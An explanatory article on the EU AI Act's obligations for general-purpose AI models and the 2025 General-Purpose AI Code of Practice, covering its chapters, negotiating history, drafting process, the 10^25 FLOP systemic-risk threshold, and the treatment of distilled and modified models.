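# The EU's code of practice for the most capable AI models: what it requires and how it can be enforced

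## What the AI Act asks of general-purpose models

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide.

The Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the law in 2021 to regulate AI products according to the risk of each use. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and legislators had to decide what to do about a technology with no single use. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, made several changes to the proposal, including a new chapter on general-purpose AI models (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). The final law still regulates products by risk and adds rules for models based on their capabilities.

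### Models and the products built on them

The Act defines an "AI system", its term for a product, as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Chatbots and programs that rank job applications are both AI systems. A general-purpose AI model is a component that such systems can be built on. The Act defines it as a model that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different systems, however its maker distributes it. Common examples are OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and the models of the French company Mistral. A model that its maker uses only for research, development or prototyping falls outside the definition until it goes on the market.

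The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company, person or public body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This applies whether or not the provider charges for the model. The European Commission's guidance notes that it also applies wherever the provider is based, so American and Chinese developers who offer models in the EU are providers too.

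A provider that builds its own model into a product and puts the product on the market has also placed the model on the market, so it cannot avoid the model rules by never offering the model separately. This comes from the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), which the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites on this point. The only exception is for a model used purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to anything the provider offers to others and the use does not affect people's rights. The exception does not cover the most capable models.

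The Act's rules for AI systems depend on how a system is used. The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace. It places heavy requirements on "high-risk" uses, which include exam scoring, credit scoring and CV sorting. Some other systems carry lighter duties. For instance, people must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot. Most systems fall into the lowest class, with minimal or no risk.

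Rules for models cannot work this way, because a model's developer does not know everything that others will build with it. If a software firm builds a CV-sorting tool on another company's model, the firm is the provider of a high-risk system and is responsible for the tool. The developer is still responsible for the model, and its duties include telling the firm enough about the model for the firm to meet its own obligations. The two companies may also have different supervisors, because the Commission alone supervises models, while national authorities oversee many of the systems.

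The Act classifies AI systems as "high-risk" according to their use, but applies the term "systemic risk" to general-purpose models. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced of these models, with a significant impact on the EU market, that can spread at scale. The impact may come from the model's reach or from its foreseeable effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act calls a model in this top tier a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", shortened here to "systemic-risk model". A model can be in this tier before anyone puts it to a high-risk use, and many less capable models can also power high-risk products.

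### Two levels of duty

Article 53 of the Act applies to all general-purpose models and sets out four duties. The European Commission's *Article 53* page has their current wording.

The provider must write technical documentation of the model and keep it up to date. The documentation covers how the provider trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations. The provider has to share it only when asked by a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

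Providers must also give a second set of information to downstream companies, those that want to build the model into their own systems. It must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. Providers may still protect their trade secrets and intellectual property.

Third, the provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law allows rights holders to opt their works out of text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of material, and the policy must include a way to find and respect these opt-outs. Finally, the provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the model's training content, using a template from the AI Office.

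Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and distribute it, and publish its weights (the numbers that training produces) along with information on its architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the public summary. Systemic-risk models do not qualify for the exemption, even if they are open-source.

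Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models, chiefly those trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. On the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, part of a website on the Act that this non-profit runs, these providers must also:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
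- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents, such as a death or a disruption of critical infrastructure in which the model was involved, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible remedies;
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure it runs on.

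The table sets the eight duties side by side, with the part of the Code of Practice that deals with each.

| Duty | Models | Recipient named in the Act | Chapter of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All, except open-source models without systemic risk | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Transparency |
| Information for downstream companies | All, except open-source models without systemic risk | Companies building systems on the model | Transparency |
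| Copyright policy | All | None | Copyright |
| Summary of training content | All | The public | None (AI Office template) |
| Model evaluation | Systemic-risk models | None | Safety and Security |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Systemic-risk models | None | Safety and Security |
| Incident reporting | Systemic-risk models | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Safety and Security |
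| Cybersecurity | Systemic-risk models | None | Safety and Security |

A provider can meet most of Article 53 by writing documents, keeping them current, and handing them over or publishing them. Article 55 concerns what the provider does with the model and how well, but it does not specify how much testing is enough, which risks a provider must look for, or when a risk is too great to release the model. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the Act "relatively vague" on how providers should meet its requirements, and gave the duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" as its example.

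### The Code and its three chapters

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is meant to fill that gap. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting over about nine months, with companies, civil society groups and academics taking part. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary for providers. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55, though following it is not conclusive proof.

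The code consists of Commitments, which state in general terms what a signatory undertakes, and numbered Measures under each Commitment, which spell out how. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter concerns only the small number whose models carry systemic risk. Other providers can therefore ignore that chapter, which is the longest. A company can also sign only part of the code. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter and has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

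The Transparency chapter has a single Commitment, built around a standard form. Signatories fill in details such as the model's technical specifications, licence, intended uses, training method, data sources and energy consumption. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they keep the record for at least ten years after release and normally answer a downstream company's request within 14 days. The form omits some of the documentation the Act requires for systemic-risk models, which the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* leaves to the Safety and Security chapter.

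The Copyright chapter also has one Commitment, with five Measures. Signatories agree to write and follow a copyright policy. When collecting training data from the web, they agree not to bypass paywalls and to obey robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner tells automated collectors what not to access. They also agree to take technical steps against outputs that infringe copyright and to name a contact for complaints from rights holders.

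The Safety and Security chapter contains ten Commitments, whose full wording is in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. In brief, signatories undertake to:

1. adopt a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how they assess and limit systemic risk in all their models, and keep it up to date;
2. identify the systemic risks of each model through a structured process, and write scenarios of how each risk could come about;
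3. analyse every risk they have identified, using model evaluations, estimates and monitoring after release;
4. set criteria for acceptable risk, and decide by them whether to go on with developing, releasing or using the model;
5. put safety measures in place throughout the model's life, so that its risks stay acceptable;
6. protect the model and its hardware against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release;
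7. send the AI Office a Model Report, which sets out the model's risks and the case for accepting them, around the time the model goes on the market;
8. assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation, and give those responsible the resources they need;
9. track, document and report serious incidents;
10. keep records of how they carry out the chapter, and publish summaries of the Framework and Model Reports where necessary.

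Commitments 6 and 9 closely match Article 55's duties on cybersecurity and incidents. Most of the others elaborate the remaining two duties, evaluation and the assessment and mitigation of risk, which the Act covers in a few lines. Commitment 4 goes furthest beyond the Act's wording. Article 55 requires a provider to mitigate systemic risks, while the Code also requires it to write down what level of risk it would accept and to use that level to decide whether to proceed.

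### Codes of practice and codes of conduct

The AI Act provides for two separate instruments, codes of practice and codes of conduct, but press and politicians often call both "codes of conduct". France, Germany and Italy used that term in November 2023, when they proposed self-regulation for the models that the Code now covers.

Article 56 governs codes of practice for general-purpose models. The AI Office encourages and facilitates their drafting. The Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, must aim for codes that cover at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission then publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate (Future of Life Institute, *Article 56*).

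Codes of conduct come under Article 95 and concern AI systems. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 95*, their main purpose is to get companies whose products are not high-risk to apply some of the high-risk requirements anyway. They can also promote goals such as energy efficiency, AI literacy or accessibility for people with disabilities. A single company can write its own code.

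A company that ignores a code of conduct breaks no obligation, because the Act does not impose those requirements on its product. A provider can decline to sign the Code of Practice and show compliance another way, but it must still meet every obligation in Article 53 and, if its model carries systemic risk, Article 55.

A second code of practice covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content. It helps companies comply with Article 50, which deals with deepfakes and similar material, and the European Commission collects signatures for it separately. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported more than 180 signatories to a voluntary code on transparency, which was evidently the labelling code. The Commission lists 21 signatories to the general-purpose Code, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter.

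### When the duties apply

Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for a code of practice, but the drafters finished more than two months late, so providers had the final text for only 23 days before the duties began. The Commission and the AI Board endorsed the Code on 1 August, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), an overview by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

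The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. A model that entered the EU market in October 2025 had to comply from its first day, but its provider faced no fine if it did not. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had come into force. It amended the AI Act to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, but left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. News of a "delayed" AI Act refers to the high-risk requirements.

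Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply with the Act. These models include GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which CSET counted as systemic-risk models in July 2025. Models released since August 2025 have had no such transition period.

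## Why the most capable models have rules of their own

Article 53 of the AI Act is a horizontal rule, meaning that it applies in the same form to every general-purpose AI model. Article 55 is a specialised rule because it applies only to models with systemic risk, which the Act ties mainly to how capable a model is.

What these terms mean depends on the class being considered. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the law, called the whole Act "horizontal legislation" in a December 2023 press release from the Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. In his usage the class is all AI, in every industry, so even Article 53 is a special rule for one kind of technology.

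### One provider, two models

Suppose a company offers two general-purpose models in the EU, a small one trained with 10^24 arithmetic operations and a frontier one trained with 10^26. For both models, it must carry out the four duties of Article 53 and cooperate with the Commission and national authorities. For the frontier model, it must also carry out the four duties of Article 55 and notify the Commission. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists this notification among the extra obligations. If the company signs the whole Code, two Commitments apply to the small model and twelve to the frontier model.

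Suppose the company's tests show that both models give useful help with breaking into computer networks. For the small model, the company must record its evaluation results in the technical documentation, but Article 53 does not require it to run any particular test or to reduce the risk. For the frontier model, the company must assess and mitigate the risk, and under the Code it may have to hold back the release.

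The gap widens if the company releases both models as open source, because only the small one then escapes the documentation duties.

### The negotiations of late 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal concerned particular applications of AI. The Council's position in late 2022 would have extended the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI, once the Commission had worked out how. Parliament went further in June 2023. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*, it introduced the term "foundation model" for a large model that others can adapt to many tasks, and proposed obligations for all such models, whatever their risk category.

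Independent open-source developers could not have met those obligations, according to Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023). In July 2023 Open Future, an advocacy group, joined Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face and others in proposing basic duties for every foundation model and a second set for models that well-resourced organisations deploy at scale. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023) reports that the Commission suggested something similar during talks on 2 and 3 October.

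By the session of 24 October, a deal on tiers looked close. Negotiators considered identifying top-tier models by their amount of training data, parameter count, computing resources and benchmark scores, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023). They also wanted to spare start-ups, Gulf News reported. The talks broke down on 10 November because larger member states wanted to withdraw the tiers.

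France, Germany and Italy proposed the alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), an informal negotiating paper. They argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications and that the Act should regulate those. For foundation models, they opposed both "un-tested norms" and a two-tier approach, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was a model card, a document describing how a model works, what it can do and what its limits are. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could add them later if developers repeatedly broke the codes and did not correct the breaches.

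Parliament had proposed that a code should at first bind only the major providers, most of them American. The three governments wanted the same rules for everyone. According to Reuters's *EU AI Act* (2023), they feared that if smaller European providers were exempt, those providers would be trusted less and lose customers.

Businesses were divided as the talks neared their end, according to Stanford CRFM (2023), a Stanford University centre that studies foundation models. Mistral complained loudly about the burden of compliance, and developers in the trade association DigitalEurope opposed two tiers. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who later helped to write the Code, both wanted requirements on foundation models.

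On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise. It replaced "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models", required up-to-date documentation for all of them and, in response to the three governments, introduced codes of practice. Parliament's negotiators replied five days later in a working document. DLA Piper reported that they could accept codes if these complemented horizontal transparency requirements and if smaller companies, civil society and academia drafted them. They rejected codes as a replacement for law because an approach "based entirely on self-regulation cannot produce safe AI systems", according to a passage quoted by Open Future. For models with systemic risk, they wanted binding duties on documentation, testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact.

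The two sides still disagreed on 27 November, when the Spanish presidency, negotiating for the Council, made clear that it would not go beyond codes of conduct. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that six technology industry groups wrote to the negotiators the same day to ask for "a process of co-regulation", in which public authorities and companies share the work of making rules.

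Parliament and Council reached a deal on 8 December that would place transparency duties on all general-purpose models and further binding duties on those with systemic risk. The European Commission said in *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* that codes of practice would put these further duties into operation, and that it would develop the codes with industry, scientists, civil society and others.

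The three governments lost on the main points, since the Act has two tiers and fines, but they did get a code for the details. Parliament got binding duties, though not all those it had asked for. The December deal included energy-efficiency reporting among the top-tier duties, but the final Article 55 has no energy duty. Energy use is instead covered in the documentation for general-purpose models.

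### The argument for a specialised code

The case for this arrangement rests on three premises:

1. Some serious risks come from what a model can do, whichever product it is part of.
2. Companies that build on the model cannot remove those risks.
3. The methods for measuring and limiting the risks change too fast for a statute.

If the first two claims hold, the law should place duties on the developers of the most capable models. If the third also holds, the law should leave the details to a text that is easier to revise.

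The European Commission's *Recital 111*, which explains how the Act classifies models, states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". If a model can guide a novice through an attack on a hospital's network, every product built on it can do the same unless someone blocks that ability.

France, Germany and Italy opposed regulating the models themselves. The same model can summarise case law or write malware, and they thought only the harmful use called for regulation. The German digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters, "We need to regulate the applications and not the technology".

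How a model is used clearly matters, and the Act allows for this. *Recital 110*, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, lists misuse, a model's autonomy and its access to tools among the influences on systemic risk. But a law on applications places duties on whoever sells or runs a product for a given purpose. This suits CV sorting, where there is a business to supervise. Someone who uses a general chatbot to plan an attack is not selling a product and will not comply with product rules, so the model's supplier is the one regulators can reach in advance. The objection is therefore strong for harms from ordinary business use, which the Act's high-risk rules cover anyway, and weak for deliberate misuse.

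The Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act & foundation models* argued for duties on model developers from the standpoint of smaller firms. Some risks emerge during a model's initial development. If duties applied only to applications, a start-up building on the model would have to correct flaws it did not create and might not be able to fix. Stanford CRFM added that model developers often have the bargaining power to shape contracts with the companies that depend on them. A small customer therefore cannot count on negotiating for the information or fixes it needs.

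The argument that developers should bear duties because start-ups cannot retrain their models seems to apply to many models outside the top tier, since a start-up cannot retrain a modest model either. A weaker model used in thousands of products could also do more harm overall than a stronger one with few users. For this reason, Stanford CRFM wanted the upper tier to be based on demonstrated impact, with possible measures including the number of paying customers, applications built on the model, users and queries.

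Part of the reply is that the upper tier's duties could be too expensive for a small developer. Stanford CRFM judged that disclosure duties for all commercial developers would cost little, because most of them already had the information. It could not estimate the cost of the upper tier's duties, but expected it to be small compared with the cost of building and running a model in that tier. Impact also becomes visible only after release, which is too late for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The Act also takes reach into account, since under Recital 111 a model can count as presenting systemic risk because of its significant impact on the EU market.

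If someone misuses a modest open-source model directly, there may still be no product company to hold responsible, and Article 55 did not require the developer to prevent the misuse. Legislators accepted this gap to spare small developers that duty.

The science of AI moves too fast for detailed tests to be written into the Act itself. The Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and ChatGPT appeared during that time. A test written into the statute in 2021 would have been out of date before it applied. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Code was meant to be "future-proof". One way was to refer to sources that change over time, such as incident databases and current risk registers, which providers can be expected to follow. Another was to accept a provider's own methods if they achieved equal or better safety with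 less burden.

Critics of this approach see two dangers. The first is that codes may be too weak. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* made this complaint, calling voluntary codes of conduct and model cards "weak substitutes". The second is that if codes do carry real weight, unelected people are making the rules. Article 55 does not specify how much risk to the public is acceptable, which is a political question.

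The 2023 compromise largely addresses the first worry, because the duties bind providers whether or not they sign the Code. The usual reply to the second is that elected legislators fixed the duties and the Code only explains one way to meet them. This is legally correct, but Article 55 leaves so much open that most of the decisions about what providers should actually do came later. The strength of the reply therefore depends on the quality of the process that produced the Code.

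### Four versions in ten months

In July 2024, before drafting began, a group of members of the European Parliament that included Benifei wrote to demand that the AI Office involve civil society, academics and companies, according to ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024). The AI Office invited participants at the end of that month and ran a public consultation, which drew 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session on 30 September.

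Four working groups covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and the internal governance of companies. The last three dealt only with systemic-risk models. Thirteen experts chaired or vice-chaired the groups and drafted the code. The AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests in the outcome. It did not pay them. Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, chaired the one on governance. Most of the experts worked at institutions outside the EU, in the United States, Britain and Canada.

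| Version | Date | Form |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 36 pages, with measures and sub-measures |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 66 pages, with commitments, measures and performance indicators |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 2 Commitments for all providers and 16 for systemic-risk models; no performance indicators |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | Three chapters, with 2 Commitments for all providers and 10 for systemic-risk models |

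Participants sent in 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second. The chairs also met providers, representatives of the member states and members of Parliament between drafts.

The last revision reduced the number of Commitments from 16 to ten, but it removed less content than that drop implies. It kept the Commitments on the Framework, on identifying and analysing risks, and on deciding whether they are acceptable. It dropped the March draft's separate Commitment to assess and mitigate risk throughout a model's life, but the fifth Commitment in the final list requires safety measures over the same period. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counts 40 Measures across the final Code's three chapters.

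Technology industry bodies said that "serious issues remain" in the third draft, including copyright, transparency and "burdensome" external risk assessments, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. The final Code still calls for independent external evaluators, though none of its ten Commitments is devoted to them. The Commission promised signatories less administrative burden and more legal certainty, as Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It refused the delay that European technology firms and some large American ones were pressing for as the Code came out, according to Dawn.

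Others pressed for a stricter code. In December 2024, Parliament's working group on the Act wanted some measures in the first draft clarified and strengthened. Benifei gave the example of information that outsiders could use to assess a model's biases, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice*. Associations and non-governmental organisations then objected to the companies' influence on the text, denouncing what Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'* described as "an intense lobbying campaign by the digital giants". When the final version appeared, Parliament's lead members on the file called it a compromise that had kept the core protections despite the lobbying.

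The complaint about influence had a basis in how the AI Office organised the work. Providers had their own workshops with the chairs. Other participants met the chairs as a group in four plenary sessions, where few of them could speak, although anyone could ask for a separate meeting. The difference has a legal ground in Article 56, which lets providers "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other experts may "support the process". Providers are also the only ones who can sign, and they know the technology best. But companies that can refuse to sign already have leverage over the text, and the workshops gave them more.

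### Whether the process was legitimate

European lawmakers have long been wary of letting industry write its own rules. Critics often called early attempts at self-regulation an inadequate substitute for law, and continental Europe was more sceptical of codes than Britain, which had a longer tradition of using them, according to *The AI Act's GPAI Code Hidden Policy Choices* (2025), a paper on EU co-regulation. Attitudes changed as digital technology sped up and as EU law began to put a regulatory backstop behind codes, starting with rules on unfair commercial practices. The Code has such a backstop, because the Commission could have imposed common rules of its own if the drafting had failed or the AI Office had found the result inadequate.

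In other respects the Code departs from earlier EU practice. Under the EU's data protection law and its Digital Services Act, companies and their associations draw up the codes and are responsible for them. European standards bodies write harmonised standards by consensus. The chairs of the Code did not need consensus, and they sometimes adopted rules that most participants opposed. This gave them some protection against capture by industry. It also gave thirteen people a great deal of influence, although the Act hardly mentions their role. *Recital 116*, the recital on codes, says only that the AI Office could consult experts where appropriate (ai-act-law.eu).

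It is hard to say who is responsible for the code. The chairs wrote the text, the providers decided whether to sign it, and the AI Office and the AI Board judged whether it was adequate. Nobody controlled all three steps, and there was no formal vote. The AI Board approved the code on 1 August 2025, only three weeks after publication, which suggests that the main parties had settled their differences before the text came out. The public cannot easily find out how, because the chairs signed a confidentiality declaration that bars them from revealing details of the drafting until July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees.

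Elected politicians had some part in drafting the code. The chairs consulted members of Parliament in every round, although Article 56 gives Parliament no role and it had no power to reject the text. National governments have seats on the AI Board, but the Board began operating only after drafting had started, and it mostly advised or observed.

The Code has a weaker democratic basis than a detailed statute would. But the alternative the Act provides is a harmonised standard, which elected politicians do not write either. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, describe the Code as a tool for the period in which outside bodies develop technical standards. The Code's drafting was fairly open compared with that of standards, with published drafts and hundreds of written comments. Its democratic basis is weakest on what level of risk to accept, because Parliament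 and Council never voted on this and the Code leaves each provider to propose a level.

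## Which models the code covers

The Safety and Security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The standard rises as the technology improves, so a model that was among the best in 2024 may no longer meet it in 2026. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

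The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published eight days after the Code, explain how the Commission interprets these rules. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They also give a much lower figure, 10^23 operations, above which a model that generates text, speech, images or video normally counts as general-purpose at all. A model that can do only one thing, such as transcribing speech, is not covered, however much computing went into it.

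### Estimating the training compute

For dense language models, in which every parameter works on every piece of text, the Commission accepts a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

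Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, which is 10% below the threshold of 10^25. With 200 billion parameters and the same data, the figure is 1.8 × 10^25, so the presumption applies.

Providers can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running for 30 days at 40% of peak, perform about 1.04 × 10^25 operations. The Commission tolerates an error of up to 30% in either kind of estimate, so the true figure for the 100-billion-parameter model could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

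The rule of thumb also leaves out some computing that the Commission counts. The table compares the two.

| Use of computing | In the rule of thumb | In the Commission's count |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run on text | Yes | Yes |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Not unless added | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public | No | Yes, including discarded data |
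| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model used for distillation | No | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | No |
| Evaluations, red-teaming and failed experiments | No | No |
| Running the model after release | No | No |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. Reinforcement learning is not among the guidelines' examples, but it changes the model's parameters, and the Commission counts all computing that contributes directly to such changes.

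Generating synthetic data can also push a model over the threshold. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 100-billion-parameter model that writes 5 trillion tokens of private training data uses about 10^24 operations. That is all the compute the smaller model had left before reaching the threshold. If its developer keeps only one sample in ten, the model reaches the threshold with 500 billion usable tokens.

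Many models solve harder problems when they can use more computing power on each answer. The threshold counts only computing done before deployment, so it leaves this out. Two models with the same amount of training compute can therefore differ considerably in what they can do.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will. Companies reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts. It may therefore be notified of a model months before the model exists. In the notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method. Signatories must have their Framework in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission.

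The provider may argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. It can do this most directly by using actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, so a provider just above that threshold has a better chance than one at ten times the threshold.

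A company cannot take its model out of the class by citing safeguards, such as the model's refusal of dangerous requests, although it can cite them later to show that it has mitigated the risk. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the company's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end on the day it informs the company, which must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

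The Commission can also add a model to the class by designating it, under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52*. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, and the training compute. The site artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the others, which are the model's types of input and output, its benchmark results and autonomy, its reach in the EU market, and its number of registered end-users. Under the Act, a model is presumed to have high reach once its provider has made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

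Designation is meant partly for models that the compute threshold misses. The European Commission has acknowledged that some less advanced models may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks). Article 51 refers to equivalent "capabilities or an impact", which gives the Commission a good textual basis for designating a model based on its impact. A provider could still object that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so popularity alone should not be enough.

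A provider whose model has been designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If a provider fails to notify the Commission when required, the Commission can still designate its model, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider may be fined. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

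### Is 10^25 still the right line?

The threshold is still 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, including the Digital Omnibus amendments. The guidelines also appear unchanged. As of May 2026, their download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), listed no version later than 18 July 2025.

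The compute threshold may change. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when technical progress makes this necessary, which the Commission can do by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that put a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk.

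The main criticism of the threshold is that it measures the compute used to train a model rather than what the model can do. The European Commission itself calls compute "an imperfect proxy". As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same level of capability with less compute, so dangerous models can fall below a fixed threshold. The largest training runs also keep growing, so a model slightly above 10^25 may be far from the frontier.

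Compute is a single number that a company can work out before training, whereas capabilities can be tested only once the model exists. Compute is therefore a reasonable trigger for notifying the regulator, although a threshold based on capability would fit the Act's definition better. The right to rebut deals with models that the compute threshold covers unnecessarily. The threshold is less effective for capable models that fall below it, which the Commission has to identify for itself.

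### Distilled models

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Training a small model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations, well below the threshold. The computing used to train the large model does not count towards this total.

The compute the parent model uses to generate training data counts, unless the data is public. If a parent with a trillion parameters generates 1 trillion of the tokens, this adds 2 × 10^24 operations and the small model stays below the threshold. Generating all 10 trillion adds 2 × 10^25 operations and puts the small model over the threshold.

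A distilled model below the compute threshold can still have high-impact capabilities, and as soon as it does, its provider has the duties that apply to systemic-risk models. But the Commission reads the rules as currently requiring notification only when a model meets the compute threshold or when a systemic-risk model is modified in certain ways. The provider of a small model with frontier abilities would therefore have to judge for itself whether the model poses systemic risk under the rules, and nobody would have to notify the Commission.

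The Commission's guidelines do not settle whether a model that a company distils from its own larger model has the same status as its parent. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model, and it mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends, so the smaller version might share its parent's status. However, the rules on counting compute leave out the parent's training, which would make little sense if the two were always one model.

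### Modified and open-weight models

A company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of the result if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. If the company cannot find or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model.

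A company that modifies a systemic-risk model beyond this threshold becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model, so it must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. When the Commission wrote the rule, it expected few modifications to be this large.

The one-third rule leaves a gap near the threshold. If one developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. But the second company has added less than a third, so it would not normally become a provider, and the first company's model remains below the threshold. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing and can change its risk more than a large amount of ordinary training. The Commission could respond that a third is only an indication and that the test is whether systemic risk changes significantly, but a company planning its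 compliance will probably rely on the number.

This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. A developer who uploads such a model to a public repository places it on the EU market and is its provider, even if another company runs the repository. An open-source licence does not exempt the provider of a model above the threshold from the Act's duties. Since most people who alter the model will not become providers, the original developer has to plan for what they might do. The Code requires safeguards robust enough for the way a model is released, including against attempts to remove them by fine-tuning.

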